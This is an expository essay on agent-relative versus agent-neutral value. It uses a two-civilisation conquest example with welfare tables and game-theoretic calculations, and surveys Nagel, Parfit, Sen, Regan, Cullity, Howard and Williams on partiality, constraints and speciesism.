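# Is the Destruction of a Civilisation Bad from Every Point of View? Agent-Relative and Agent-Neutral Evaluation

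## What agent-relative and agent-neutral mean

An outcome can be good or bad in an *agent-neutral* or an *agent-relative* way. Agent-neutral value ranks outcomes the same way for every agent. Agent-relative value ranks them differently for different agents, because it depends on each agent's relation to what is affected, such as whether the children, country or species is their own. Most people seem to recognise some value of each kind. The distinction becomes hard to avoid when one group of agents destroys another. That outcome may be bad without qualification, or it may be bad for the victims and good for the victors, with no further fact about which judgement is correct. The truth may also lie somewhere between these views.

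### Two civilisations

Two civilisations, A and B, can each attack the other or hold back. The figures below measure each civilisation's welfare, meaning how well the lives in it go.

| What happens | A's welfare | B's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Only B attacks | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Only A attacks | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Both attack | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A zero means the civilisation no longer exists. The victor does better than it would have in peace because it takes over the loser's resources. This is an example of *replacement*, a term used in later arguments. Each row is one *outcome*, meaning a whole state of affairs, including who survives and how it came about, as distinct from the act that produced it.

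Anyone who ranks the rows by total welfare gets the same order (16, 14, 12, 6). A citizen of A who ranks outcomes this way has to accept that B wiping out A would be better than A wiping out B, since 14 is more than 12. But A may well rank them differently. If A counts only its own welfare, its order is conquest (12), peace (8), mutual war (3) and its own destruction (0). B can follow the same principle and get an order in which the two conquests switch places.

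A neutral evaluation does not have to be a simple sum. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) points out that a neutral theory can also count coercion, betrayal, and some people being worse off than others through no fault of their own as bad in themselves. It can even take the past into account, so that the aim is for history as a whole to go as well as possible. Suppose an evaluator takes 9 units off any outcome in which one civilisation wipes out another. The rows now score 16, 5, 3 and 6, and mutual war ranks above either conquest. This ranking is still neutral, because A, B and a bystander all get the same one.

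A relative ranking can also give weight to the other side's welfare. Suppose A gives each unit of B's welfare some fraction *w* of the weight it gives its own. Peace then scores 8 + 8*w* for A against 12 for conquest, so A prefers peace whenever *w* is above one half. B has more to gain from conquest, so it prefers peace only if the weight it gives A's welfare is above three quarters. If the choice is only between the two conquests, A prefers its own victory as long as *w* is below six sevenths. Giving extra weight to those to whom one stands in a special relation is called *partiality*, and its degree can change which outcome an agent prefers.

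### Where the distinction comes from

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), though he called the two kinds of reason "subjective" and "objective". He held that every reason rests on a general principle: for any person *p* and event *E*, if *E* has a certain feature, then *p* has some reason to promote *E*. The reason is subjective if the description of that feature mentions *p*, and objective otherwise.

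The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates this with a phone call. Someone has a reason to ring a friend because the call would make her happy. If the reason is only that the call would make somebody happy, it is neutral, and there is an equally good reason to ring a stranger who would enjoy the call just as much. If it matters that she is a friend, the feature becomes "would make *p*'s friend happy", where *p* is the person who has the reason. The reason is then relative because the feature refers to *p*. By the same test, "would preserve a civilisation" is neutral and "would preserve *p*'s civilisation" is relative.

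The current names come from Parfit, who first applied them to whole moral theories. A theory is agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. In his example, one theory gives everybody the aim that there be less coercion. Another gives each person the aim of not coercing others himself, so it is wrong for him to coerce someone even if doing so would reduce the total amount of coercion. A *constraint* is a rule of this second kind. It forbids an act, such as killing, even when breaking the rule would prevent more acts of the same kind.

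Nagel adopted Parfit's terms in his 1979 lectures *The Limits of Objectivity*, now in the online edition of The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), and kept them in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). A reason to reduce wretchedness in the world is neutral, while a reason to pursue one's own interest is relative. If something would benefit Jones and harm Smith, Jones has a reason to want it and Smith has the same reason to want it not to happen. A and B are in the same position as Jones and Smith.

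Nagel also noticed that the two kinds of judgement commit a person to different things. Someone who accepts that B's survival has neutral value has a reason to want B to survive. If they accept only that it has value relative to B, they must agree that B has reason to fight to survive, but they need not have any preference about how the war ends.

All reasons are relative in the trivial sense, which Parfit set aside, that only those who can help have a reason to help. A third civilisation too far away to intervene has no reason to try, but that is due to its position and leaves open whether B's survival matters to everyone or only to B.

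Nagel thought that at least the absence of pain must have neutral value. If pain were bad only relative to the sufferer, a person with a headache would have a reason to take an aspirin, but there would be no reason for that person to have one. Nagel found this very peculiar. He imagined a burn patient in a hospital asking why the groans from the next bed should give *him* any reason to want his neighbour to get a painkiller. Nagel answered that the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the patient's own. He admitted that because he found this self-evident, he had trouble finding anything more certain to support it, and he called denying it unreasonable but not contradictory. Even if he was right, his argument covers only the suffering in a conquest, and showing that a painless extinction is neutrally bad would take a different argument.

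Rønnow-Rasmussen (2009), in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, lists the things writers have since applied the distinction to: values, reasons, principles, theories, aims, rules and predicates. He finds no consensus on which of these it properly belongs to. The question about the two civilisations concerns outcomes, so this section applies the distinction to value, in the sense of a ranking of outcomes. Reasons and rules can be relative too, but "relative" needs the word "reason" or "rule" beside it when it describes them.

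In *Neutral and Relative Value*, Garrett Cullity (2015) gives an everyday example of relative value. Two parents each have a child in the running for the same job, and one child gets it. It makes sense for one parent to celebrate and the other to be disappointed, and it would be odd to ask which of them is correct. Cullity compares the parents to two card players who don't disagree even though one describes a pile as on the left and the other describes it as on the right. Other value judgements do seem to contradict each other, as when people dispute whether it is good or bad that someone takes pleasure in violent pornography.

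"Good relative to" a person is not the same as "good for" that person. Claims about what is "good for" someone are usually about welfare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* observes. The table shows that conquest is good *for* A, which gets 12 instead of 8, and B's last survivor could accept this without conceding anything. The contested claim is that conquest is good *relative to* A, which *Good, Good For, and Good Relative To* glosses as good from A's point of view. Cullity also warns against confusing "good relative to me" with "good according to me". Agents can be wrong about what is good relative to them. A parent too depressed to care about a daughter's success does not judge it good, but it is still something for that parent to celebrate, and the depression keeps the parent from seeing this.

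### One conquest, four questions

Suppose that A attacks and B holds back. We can ask how good the outcome is, whether A acted wrongly, what reasons A had, and what feelings are fitting. People often answer one of these questions and think they have answered another.

*Consequentialism* is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is. Most people's morality departs from this view because it contains constraints. Suppose A could save two civilisations from destruction only by destroying a third, harmless one. Fewer civilisations would perish if A did so, but a constraint would still forbid it. Some philosophers try to fit constraints into consequentialism by letting each agent rank outcomes differently, an idea that Amartya Sen developed under the name *evaluator relativity*.

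Someone who acts wrongly may not be to blame. Parfit describes Clare, a consequentialist who gives her child some benefit when she could have given a much greater one to a stranger. Her act is wrong by her own theory, but she acts out of love for her child, and by the same theory it would be wrong for her to lose that love. Parfit lets her conclude that her act is immoral but she is not. He allows that this defence may fail if she saves her child and leaves several strangers to die. The stakes are higher still when one civilisation saves itself and another is destroyed as a result.

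The British philosopher Bernard Williams called a reason internal if it counts as a reason because of its connection with the agent's own desires, intentions and attitudes. *Internalism about reasons* is the view that all reasons are internal, so an agent has a reason to act only if it connects with something the agent cares about, or would care about after sound deliberation. If the rulers of A would not care, even on reflection, about anything that favours sparing B, then on this view they have no reason to spare B. The outcome might still be terrible. The act might still be wrong, unless calling an act wrong implies that the agent had a reason not to do it, which is disputed. Internal reasons also differ from relative ones. A reason based on the agent's own biological needs is relative because it refers back to the agent, but it is external because the agent may not care about those needs.

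Cullity uses "fitting" for the relation between praise and a praiseworthy action, or between desire and a desirable thing. Fittingness differs from having a reason, since there can be good reasons to praise people who do not deserve it. If A's generals will shoot any survivor of B who does not cheer the conquest, the survivors have a strong reason to cheer, but the threat does not make the conquest any worthier of cheering.

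Cullity proposes that good things are those it is fitting to favour. What it is fitting to favour sometimes depends on who is favouring it, and in those cases value is relative. On this account, if it is fitting for the people of B to mourn B more than it is for the people of A, then the loss of B is in that way worse relative to the people of B. This inference is open to doubt, because a widow rightly grieves more than her neighbours over the same death, yet she need not think it a worse death than other people's. Fitting grief may depend on attachment as well as badness, in which case people can rightly grieve to different degrees even if the ranking of outcomes is the same for all of them.

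Whatever the right account of relative value, favouring one's own does not by itself permit destroying others. Lecture notes on Nagel from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) set out three kinds of agent-relative reason. Reasons of autonomy limit what morality can require of people in the service of impersonal value. Reasons of obligation come from special ties, such as those to one's children. Deontological reasons are reasons not to maltreat others. A's reasons not to attack B can therefore be just as agent-relative as A's attachment to itself. A parent may hope that their child's rival does badly at an interview, but may not lock the rival in a room to keep her from it. To justify conquest by partiality, A would need to show that its special ties outweigh its duty not to maltreat B, not merely that it has such ties.

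### Realism and relativism

The distinctions so far leave open whether there are moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives a core definition of realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Some accounts add that the facts do not depend on human thought. The addition is needed here because a relativist could accept the shorter definition and say that "conquest is wrong" truly reports a fact about somebody's framework. In this report, *moral realism* therefore means that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them.

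Some philosophers prefer to leave mind-independence out. One worry, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, is that the moral status of an act nearly always depends on minds somehow, for instance on the intention behind it or the pain it causes. The realist can grant this and still hold that nobody's *opinion* of the conquest makes it bad, even if the suffering of B's people does.

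*Moral relativism* is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a moral framework, and that no framework is privileged. In *Moral relativism*, Wong (1998) describes its central doctrine as the denial that there is a single true or most justified morality. He separates this from normative relativism, the view that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people whose morality differs from one's own, so a relativist about truth can consistently condemn A and arm B.

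Relativists also differ about whose moral code counts. Suppose that A attacks B, and that A's code allows conquest while B's forbids it. According to *agent relativism*, the code of the person acting determines whether the act is wrong, so A did nothing wrong, and a survivor of B who calls the attack wrong is mistaken. The relativist Gilbert Harman argued for a view of this kind. According to *appraiser relativism*, the code that counts is that of the person judging the act. The survivor then says something true in calling the attack wrong, and so does the general in A who calls it permissible.

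Agent relativism is easily confused with the belief in agent-relative value, but they are different views. If the claim that B had an agent-relative reason to resist is true, it is true whoever says it, including A. Nagel stated explicitly that relative and neutral reasons are both objective, since an outsider can understand either kind. The choice between realism and relativism is therefore separate from the choice between relative and neutral value, and every combination can at least be stated coherently.

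| | Value is agent-neutral | Value is agent-relative |
|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | The destruction of B is bad, everyone ought to rank it low, and anyone who disagrees is mistaken. | Each civilisation ought to rank its own survival first, whatever anyone believes. |
| **Relativism** | By B's framework everyone should rank outcomes by total welfare, but no framework has special authority. | By A's framework each civilisation should rank its own survival first, and no framework has special authority. |

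People usually frame the question as a choice between the top left cell, where the destruction of B is simply bad, and the bottom right, where it is bad for one side and good for the other and nothing more can be said. Showing that parents may care more about their own children supports the right-hand column but not the bottom row, and showing that moral codes vary irreconcilably does not show that any particular code is partial. Not everyone accepts that the top right cell is stable. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the idea of a good relative to one person is confused, and Nagel himself tried in 1970 to prove that all reasons must be neutral, then gave up the argument after criticism from Nicholas Sturgeon.

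Which kind of civilisation tends to prevail is a factual question about competition, separate from which cell is correct. A realist who is certain that conquest is bad can still expect conquerors to end up with everything. In the example, each civilisation gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. A gets 12 instead of 8 if B holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if B attacks. B's payoffs are the same, except that it gets 14 instead of 12 if it attacks while A holds back. If they meet only once and each considers only its own welfare, both attack. They end up in the row that the neutral adder ranks last, and that both A and B rank below peace.

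## Formal theory: one outcome, two rankings

Few people would defend a morality on which each civilisation considers only its own welfare. A harder case is a civilisation that cares about its neighbour but cares about itself more, and thinks it right to do so. Can it consistently call its own victory the better outcome? What happens if its neighbour reasons the same way?

### Value that depends on position

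Amartya Sen introduced evaluator relativity in *Rights and Agency* (1982). Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, restates the idea in terms of functions. Suppose a morality gives each agent a function that scores every possible outcome, and each agent ought to bring about the available outcome that their function scores highest. The morality is evaluator-relative if the functions differ between agents, for instance because each parent's function gives extra weight to their own children.

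Sen used a comparison to argue that value of this kind need not be mere opinion. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east. These two claims don't contradict each other, and both can be objective.

*Objectivity and Position* (Sen 1992) later turned this into a general account. A claim about how something appears from a position is *positionally objective* if other people in that position would observe the same thing. For example, the moon looks small from the Earth, even though it looked big to Neil Armstrong. Some decisions are positionally objective too. If a friend tosses a fair coin and hides it under her palm, she knows how it landed, but anyone who can't see it should still bet as if the chance of heads were one half. Sen contrasts positional objectivity with subjective belief, such as that of a racist who never checks his opinions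 against observation. He also contrasts it with *trans-positional* objectivity, which people reach by comparing and combining what they see from different positions. He warns that an appropriate combined view may not always exist.

People in the same position can agree and still be wrong. When Sen gave his lecture, people in Kerala lived longer than those in any other Indian state but also reported the most illness, while people in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh reported very little illness and had extremely high death rates. Schooling and access to doctors had made Keralans better at noticing what was wrong with them. The low rate of reported illness in Bihar could be explained, but it was a poor guide to people's health. Likewise, everyone in A may see the conquest of B as good when it is not good even relative to A.

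Much also depends on what counts as part of a position. A terrified man may mistake a rolled umbrella for a gun. If his position includes his terror, other people in it would see a gun too, and Sen accepts that the observation is then positionally objective. Almost any observation would be positionally objective under such a broad definition. Similarly, if A's position includes its contempt for B, it is just as easy to establish that the conquest is good from A's position. A defender of relative value who wants to make a more substantial claim has to restrict positions to facts such as kinship, membership, or having carried out the act.

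Sen's ethical examples concern what people have done themselves. Macbeth has reason to view Duncan's death differently from everyone else because he murdered him, and Othello cannot view Desdemona's death as a bystander might. Each death is worse relative to the man who caused it. If Sen is right, the conquest of B may be *worse* relative to A than relative to a distant observer, even though A won, because A carried it out.

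### Regan's reply

Before arguing against evaluator relativity, Regan defends it against the objection that it makes moral judgements fail to be *universalisable*. A judgement is universalisable if what is right for one person is right for anyone in relevantly similar circumstances. Jones should help his son Tommy, while Smith, faced with the same two children, should help his own son John. Their duties differ if we name the children, but both men have the same duty to help their own child. "Defend your own civilisation" is universalisable in the same way. A morality on which Jones must value wilderness and Smith must value energy-intensive activities would not be universalisable if nothing about the two men explained the difference.

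Regan mainly objects to the comparison with Everest. The light that reaches an observer in the south has a different pattern from the light that reaches one in the east, and this fully explains why the mountain looks different to them. Suppose Jones's son Tommy breaks his leg. Jones says it is terrible, and Smith says it's a shame but not as bad as Jones makes out. Nothing in this case explains the difference between their judgments as the light explains the difference between the two views of Everest. Saying that Jones sees "my son's broken leg" and Smith sees "somebody else's son's broken leg" doesn't help, because these are two descriptions of one leg, whereas the two appearances of Everest are two different things. If Jones were instead judging what the accident does to his own relationship with Tommy, the men would be judging different things, but this would mean that Jones values Tommy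 only as "my son" and not as Tommy.

Regan comes closest to making sense of relative badness with the idea that Jones ought to *care* more than Smith does. But he regards this as a different idea, as the example of the grieving widow suggests.

In his main argument, Regan grants that "good from a point of view" has a meaning and asks whether it can explain why acts are right, as consequentialists need it to. He does not claim to have shown that the phrase is incoherent. He tries three meanings, which the two civilisations can illustrate.

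Perhaps, if the conquest of B is good from A's position, people in A may simply call it good. Then a citizen of A will have to say that B would be right to destroy A even though the result would be bad. Her only explanation can be that the result is good from B's position, but she must consider that evaluation mistaken. It might excuse B, but she cannot use an evaluation she rejects to explain why the act was right.

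Perhaps instead the phrase applies only when people are deciding or judging what A should do. Then "good from A's position" means only "what A ought to bring about", which repeats the verdict that A should act and gives no reason for it.

The remaining option, which Regan thinks Sen intended, follows the Everest model closely. Evaluations have a meaning outside decisions, but they always include a reference to a position. The conquest is then good from A's position and terrible from B's, and people on both sides can assert both truths. This leaves the question of why A should act on what is good from A's position. Regan thinks the answer "because it is A's position" says very little. A does occupy that position, but nothing in the evaluations themselves singles it out. An agent who acts on one evaluation has to pass over the rest, whereas someone looking at Everest never has to prefer one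 view to another.

Regan uses the same argument to defend part of G. E. Moore's attack on egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue only his or her own good. Moore argued that if my good is worth pursuing, its existence must be good, and then everyone has the same reason to promote it. He concluded that the egoist must say of each person's good that it is the only good, which is a contradiction. Regan agrees with Bernard Williams that egoists do not contradict themselves, since an egoist can consistently say that each person should do one thing rather than another. But Regan argues that the egoist cannot present this as a consequentialist theory, in which the goodness of outcomes accounts for the rightness of acts.

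Regan admits that his objection to the Everest reading is weaker than the other two. A neutral theory explains rightness more completely, since nobody has to choose between points of view, but a theory may not need to be that complete. Cullity's account of relative value also offers a way to close the gap between value and choice. If "good relative to A" means "what it is fitting for A to favour", then A can fittingly choose an action that belongs to the outcome A fittingly prefers. The dispute then depends entirely on whether it is fitting for A to prefer B's destruction to peace. Regan could still reply that this is only an account of what each side should care about, and that it should not be put in terms of "good".

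Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, keeps value neutral and argues that the relativity belongs in practical reasoning. He starts from Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, in which Captain Vere condemns an innocent sailor to death. The philosopher Peter Winch said that he could not have done what Vere did, yet that in a sense Vere acted rightly for someone in his situation. Thomas wants to allow that two people can agree about all the values at stake and still reach different verdicts about what to do. Regan makes the related observation that few parents think a benefit to their own child is a greater good than the same benefit to the neighbour's. They just think they are entitled to favour their own. If partiality usually works like this, the fact that people fight for their own civilisation is poor evidence that they regard its survival as the better outcome.

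### Counting one's own side five times

If relative rankings do make sense, and each civilisation gives its own welfare five times the weight of the other's, the earlier welfare figures produce these scores.

| What happens | A's ranking | B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 48 | 48 |
| Only B attacks | 14 | 70 |
| Only A attacks | 60 | 12 |
| Both attack | 18 | 18 |

If B holds back, A gets 60 by attacking and 48 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 18 by attacking and 14 by holding back. Attacking therefore *dominates* for A, meaning that it is better whatever B does. It also dominates for B (70 against 48 if A holds back, and 18 against 12 if A attacks). So both attack and both score 18, although each would have scored 48 by its own ranking if both had held back. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by betraying the other, but both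 end up worse off as a result. Here, though, neither side is selfish, since each gives real weight to the other's welfare.

Whether this happens depends on how partial each civilisation is. Let *m* be the weight a civilisation gives its own welfare. If B holds back, A scores 12*m* by attacking and 8*m* + 8 by holding back, so attacking is better when *m* is above 2. If B attacks, A scores 3*m* + 3 by attacking and 14 by holding back, so attacking is better when *m* is above 11/3, or about 3.7. Attacking dominates for A only when both conditions hold, so *m* must be above 11/3. For B, the same comparisons give thresholds of 4/3 and 3, so attacking dominates when *m* is above 3. Peace beats mutual war on both rankings at any positive weight, because 8*m* + 8 is more than 3*m* + 3.

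Milder partiality is also dangerous. If both civilisations use a weight of two and a half, each ought to attack if the other holds back and accept destruction if the other attacks, so the first to commit to attacking wins everything. At a weight of one, which gives the neutral ranking by total welfare, each ought to hold back whatever the other does.

Regan argues that no neutral theory can produce a true prisoner's dilemma. He accepts that people can each act rightly, given what the others are doing, and still produce a disaster. This can happen, for example, under the neutral ranking with a 9-unit penalty for conquest. If B is going to attack, A does better by fighting back (6 versus 5), and so does B if A is going to attack (6 versus 3), so mutual war can persist with neither side in the wrong. But if either side holds back, the other does better by holding back too, which gives the best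 outcome, so this is not a true prisoner's dilemma.

Regan also objects that an evaluator-relative morality rules out sincere advice. Suppose B asks A what to do, and A knows that at a weight of five B ought to attack. The outcome ranks higher for A if B holds back, so A ought to recommend peace while preparing for war. Under neutral theories people should occasionally give insincere advice too, for instance to someone who always does the opposite of what he is told, but the purpose is then to get the listener to do the right thing, whereas A's purpose is to get B to do the wrong thing. One could add a separate duty of sincerity, but Regan replies that advice is only one of the many ways in which people influence each other, and each of them would offer the same perverse incentive. His underlying complaint is that such a morality sets people's aims in everything they do and those aims conflict,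 so harmony between people cannot be even an ideal within it.

### Parfit's charge of self-defeat

Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if, when everyone successfully follows it, they achieve the aims it gives each of them less well than if nobody had followed it. He argues that ordinary morality often has this defect because it contains special obligations. Suppose two strangers each have four children in mortal danger and cannot communicate. Each can save either one of his own children or three of the other's. Two children live if both save their own, but six live if both save the other's. Similarly, if all governments give priority to their own citizens, the citizens of every country can end up worse off than if no government did.

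This criticism does not assume that total welfare is what counts, since the 18 that each civilisation gets from mutual war is low on its *own* ranking. Parfit thinks that egoists can dismiss such cases, because egoism is a theory of what is rational for one individual and need not succeed as a policy for a group. But morality, on most accounts, is about how we should all act. For a Kantian, people should do only what they could rationally will everyone to do, and no parent could rationally will that all parents prioritise their own children when this is worse for every child.

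He would revise ordinary morality only where it defeats itself. In those cases everyone should ideally give up the priority, and each person ought to do so in practice if enough others will. With two civilisations, "enough" means both, so A ought to hold back if it believes that B will. If they can communicate, their morality needs no revision, because promising to hold back on condition that B promises the same is the best thing A can do for its own people. A's existing morality therefore requires it to seek a treaty.

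Parfit points out that the argument stops short of full neutrality. If everyone adopted wholly neutral aims, most people's present aims would be better achieved, but not everyone's. The rich and powerful, who have bodyguards and attendants, can rationally accept a world in which nobody helps strangers. A strong civilisation facing a weak one is in a similar position. If B cannot attack, A chooses between 60 and 48, and conquest is not self-defeating for A. Parfit's argument gives rough equals a reason to restrain themselves, but it does not protect the defenceless.

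Constraints can also create a dilemma, without any favouritism. Semrau and Forcehimes, in *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better*, object to any moral theory on which, in some possible situation, everyone would have more reason to prefer the world where all act wrongly to the one where all act rightly. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, retells their main example. Charlie and Debbie each have a desire to kill that will lead them to murder three children each. Each also has a drug that will prevent one of their own killings if they take it, or two of the other's if they give it away. If what matters most to each is that they themselves do not kill, each ought to take their own drug, and then each kills two children. If they had swapped drugs, each would have killed one.

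Hammerton replies that this restates Parfit's problem, at least on the plausible assumption that the aims a theory gives people match what they should prefer under that theory. Parfit's solution should therefore work here too. A consequentialist theory has only one rule, to bring about the best outcome, so the solution has to go into the ranking of outcomes rather than into an extra rule. Wherever universal compliance would be worse relative to everyone than universal non-compliance, Hammerton places the outcome in which all cooperate at the top of each agent's ranking. In the example, peace would then rank above conquest for A, despite the 60. A ought to hold back if B does but still ought to fight if B attacks, so the dilemma becomes a problem of trust.

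Hammerton argues that small repairs to a good theory are legitimate, and that this one corrects a real mistake Parfit had identified, that of judging acts one at a time and ignoring what people do together. He also cites several philosophers, among them Arthur Kuflik and Kieran Setiya, who argue that ordinary morality already contains rules or assumptions that prevent such cases, in which case it needs no repair. The proposal has an odd consequence for conquest. Peace ranks above conquest for A when B is armed, but once B is unable to fight back, the repair no longer applies and conquest ranks first again. Anyone who thinks that attacking a helpless people is at least as bad as attacking an armed one will want a different explanation of what is wrong with conquest.

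Some philosophers deny that a morality must pass Parfit's test. Budolfson does so in the title of a working paper, *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues that a self-defeating theory can still be consistent, guide action and provide a standard for criticism. A can choose to hold back, but it cannot choose peace, because that also requires the other side to hold back. It would be strange to criticise A for passing up an option it never had. Fullhart is willing to grant that morality is a collective code, but then a theory's failure as a code for everyone shows only that it is not the correct *moral* theory, and leaves open what A should do all things considered. He adds that in repeated dilemmas each party usually gains by cooperating, because others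 can reward or punish it later. This offers little reassurance here, since a destroyed civilisation cannot punish anyone.

### Turning constraints into rankings

Giving more weight to one's own welfare is only one way to form a relative ranking. Following Sen, James Dreier, Jennie Louise and Douglas Portmore have used relative rankings mainly to represent constraints. They count the act itself as part of the outcome, then place outcomes in which an agent does the forbidden act very low in that agent's ranking. Howard calls this method the standard recipe in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*. If A destroyed one civilisation to save two others, the outcome would then be worse relative to A than if A had not done so, and a consequentialist could agree that A must not do it.

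The method can also combine strong partiality with a ban on conquest. Suppose each civilisation still counts its own welfare five times but subtracts a penalty from any outcome in which it destroys the other. A prefers peace to conquest if its penalty exceeds 12 (the gap between 60 and 48), and B does if its penalty exceeds 22. With penalties that large, each ought to hold back as long as the other does, but may still fight if attacked. So an agent-relative evaluation of outcomes need not make victory good for the victor.

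Cullity shows that a neutral ranking can account for part of the constraint against torture. It could count torturing someone *in order to prevent two other tortures* as more than twice as bad as an ordinary torture, so that nobody ought to do it. But suppose someone is about to do it anyway and a bystander could step in. Most people who accept the constraint think the torturer should stop, but also that the bystander should not intervene, since intervening would lead to two tortures instead of one. The torturer and the bystander face the same pair of outcomes, and a neutral ranking has to place one above the other, so it must be wrong about what one of them should do. If each person has a separate ranking, both judgements can be right.

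Dreier and Louise suggest that any consistent set of opinions about right action can take this form, which might make the form seem empty. Cullity disagrees, partly because the form cannot represent dilemmas in which every option is wrong. More importantly, relative-value consequentialists make the substantive claim that acts are right because of the value of outcomes, and a person can reject that claim while agreeing with every verdict about which acts are right.

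### Schroeder's objection and Howard's answer

Mark Schroeder has argued that these relative rankings have little to do with goodness. Much of consequentialism's appeal comes from the thought that it can never be wrong to do what is best. As Howard explains the objection, "best" here has its ordinary meaning, which is not "best relative to me". If the relative phrase means "best *for* me", the theory becomes a form of egoism. If it means something else, critics say we understand it no better than "orange relative to me". Cullity accepts that ordinary English has no phrase for relative goodness, but thinks words such as "desirable" already express a relation of the right kind. A plate of oysters can be desirable for someone who enjoys oysters and not for someone who doesn't.

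Consequentialists who want constraints can't easily go back to the ordinary sense of "better" either. Schroeder imagines that Hans, Franz and Jens must each decide whether to kill someone to prevent the other two from killing. Assume that one killing is always better than two that include it. If Hans must not kill, the outcome in which Jens and Franz kill must be better than the one in which Hans does. Jens killing alone is better still, so it is also better than Hans killing alone. But Jens must not kill either, so by the same reasoning, Hans killing alone is better than Jens killing alone. Both conclusions cannot be true if "better" means the same thing for everyone.

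Howard avoids the contradiction by distinguishing more outcomes instead of more kinds of value. Many consequentialists care about how an agent conceives of the possible results. For example, Lois Lane needs someone to save the world and has enough phone battery for only one call. She thinks of Clark Kent as an office worker and doesn't know that he is Superman. Either call would bring the same man, yet it makes sense for her to rank "Superman comes" above "Clark Kent comes". Similarly, Hans's thought "I kill" presents the event differently from the thought "Hans kills", even though both are about the same killing. Howard holds that only Hans can have the first-person thought, so only Hans faces the outcome it describes.

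Suppose everyone agrees on a single ranking in which any first-person killing is worse than two killings by others. Hans compares "I kill" with "Jens and Franz kill" and ought not to kill. Jens makes the corresponding comparison and ought not to kill either. The contradiction depended on both men having the same outcome among their options, and no first-person killing is an option for both. "Better" keeps its ordinary, neutral meaning throughout.

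This solution has drawbacks, several of which Howard acknowledges. It implies that a killing is worse when the killer thinks of it as his own, which sounds odd. Howard gives no independent defence of this claim, but says that anyone who accepts both neutral consequentialism and constraints has reason to accept it. The solution also seems to give everyone a reason to regard an outcome as bad even though only one person can think about it. And the special badness disappears when a policy-maker adds up value across people, because every killing is then somebody else's. Howard regards this last drawback as a feature of constraints in general, but it is awkward for decisions about war, which governments make on behalf of millions. Extending the idea to "we destroy them" would require deciding whose thought that is.

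### What the calculations leave open

Howard points out that his approach and the standard recipe are closely related formally. We can say that Hans and Jens rank the same outcomes differently, or that they apply the same ranking to different outcomes, and a logical technique called currying converts one description into the other. Howard thinks the choice still matters philosophically, because only his version keeps the ordinary meaning of "good". But if the two descriptions yield the same verdicts about what everyone should do, we cannot use those verdicts to tell which one is true.

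Formal work has shown that evaluator-relative moralities can be coherent and universalisable, so the idea that A and B should rank the outcomes differently is not a simple contradiction. It has also shown that such a view can leave few neutral facts about which outcomes are better. At a weight of five, the two rankings agree on only one of the six possible comparisons between outcomes, which is that peace is better than mutual war. If "neutrally better" means "better relative to everyone", this is the only neutral fact in the table, and there is none about whether either conquest is worse than peace.

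Cullity rejects that definition because two equally deserving runners may each rightly want to win outright, even though the best result, impartially considered, is a tie. He proposes that an outcome is neutrally good if a *fittingly impartial* spectator would favour it. Someone who accepts relative value can then also say that B's destruction is neutrally bad. But the spectator needs a basis for her judgement. She might add up welfare, or subtract 9 for every extinction, and no theorem establishes which is right. The formal theory also gives no support for a weight of five over a weight of one.

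Regan said much the same about his own arguments. He thought neither side could settle the matter without an account of why the things it calls good are good, and nobody had produced a satisfactory one. He added that people might be drawn to Sen's view by a suspicion he did not share, that any argument able to explain why there is objective value might also explain why there are several equally objective points of view on it.

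## Thought experiments about alien conquest and species loyalty

The calculations for A and B leave open how much extra weight, if any, a civilisation may give its own survival. Philosophers often use imagined cases to explore this question. In one well-known case, aliens who are more advanced than humans, and perhaps morally better, come to Earth, and people have to decide whether to resist them.

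### Williams and the cosmic point of view

The story comes from *The Human Prejudice* (Williams, 2008), a lecture that Bernard Williams gave late in life and that was published after his death. In it, he defends giving human beings special consideration simply because they are human.

Williams starts by rejecting what he calls the cosmic point of view, a standpoint from which things matter, or fail to matter, absolutely. He thinks there is no such standpoint, and so no test of cosmic significance for human activities to fail. In his view, earlier writers who disagreed about humanity's importance all made the mistake of assuming that this standpoint exists. Many Renaissance writers thought that humans ranked high from it. Luther thought humanity was wretched, but also that its wretchedness was of central concern to God. Later writers looked at the size of the universe and concluded that human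 life had almost no significance.

People who favour humans therefore don't have to believe that humans are more important from every point of view. They may mean only that humans are more important *to us*. This claim is agent-relative, so alien visitors who made the equivalent claim would be saying that their own species is more important to them.

Critics call the preference *speciesism*, by analogy with racism and sexism, and say that it is a prejudice unless some further reason supports it. Williams answers that "it's a human being" already works as a reason. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking anything else about them. A critic may say that what matters is being a *person*, meaning a creature with capacities such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those capacities should matter. If they matter because we value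 them, then we value human beings too, and neither preference has a firmer basis. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, the critic has brought back the cosmic point of view.

Williams also attacks the Ideal Observer, an imaginary judge who takes on all the world's suffering equally and whom many utilitarians use to correct for bias. Williams thinks that anyone who did this, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. The utilitarian Peter Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu reply that this objection works only against someone who counts suffering and ignores happiness. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes their replies and defends Williams. Grau thinks a sane and decent person who felt all the world's suffering would get little consolation from feeling its pleasures as well. That may be true, but it concerns how much a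 person can bear, and a bystander can compare the outcomes for A and B without living through their war.

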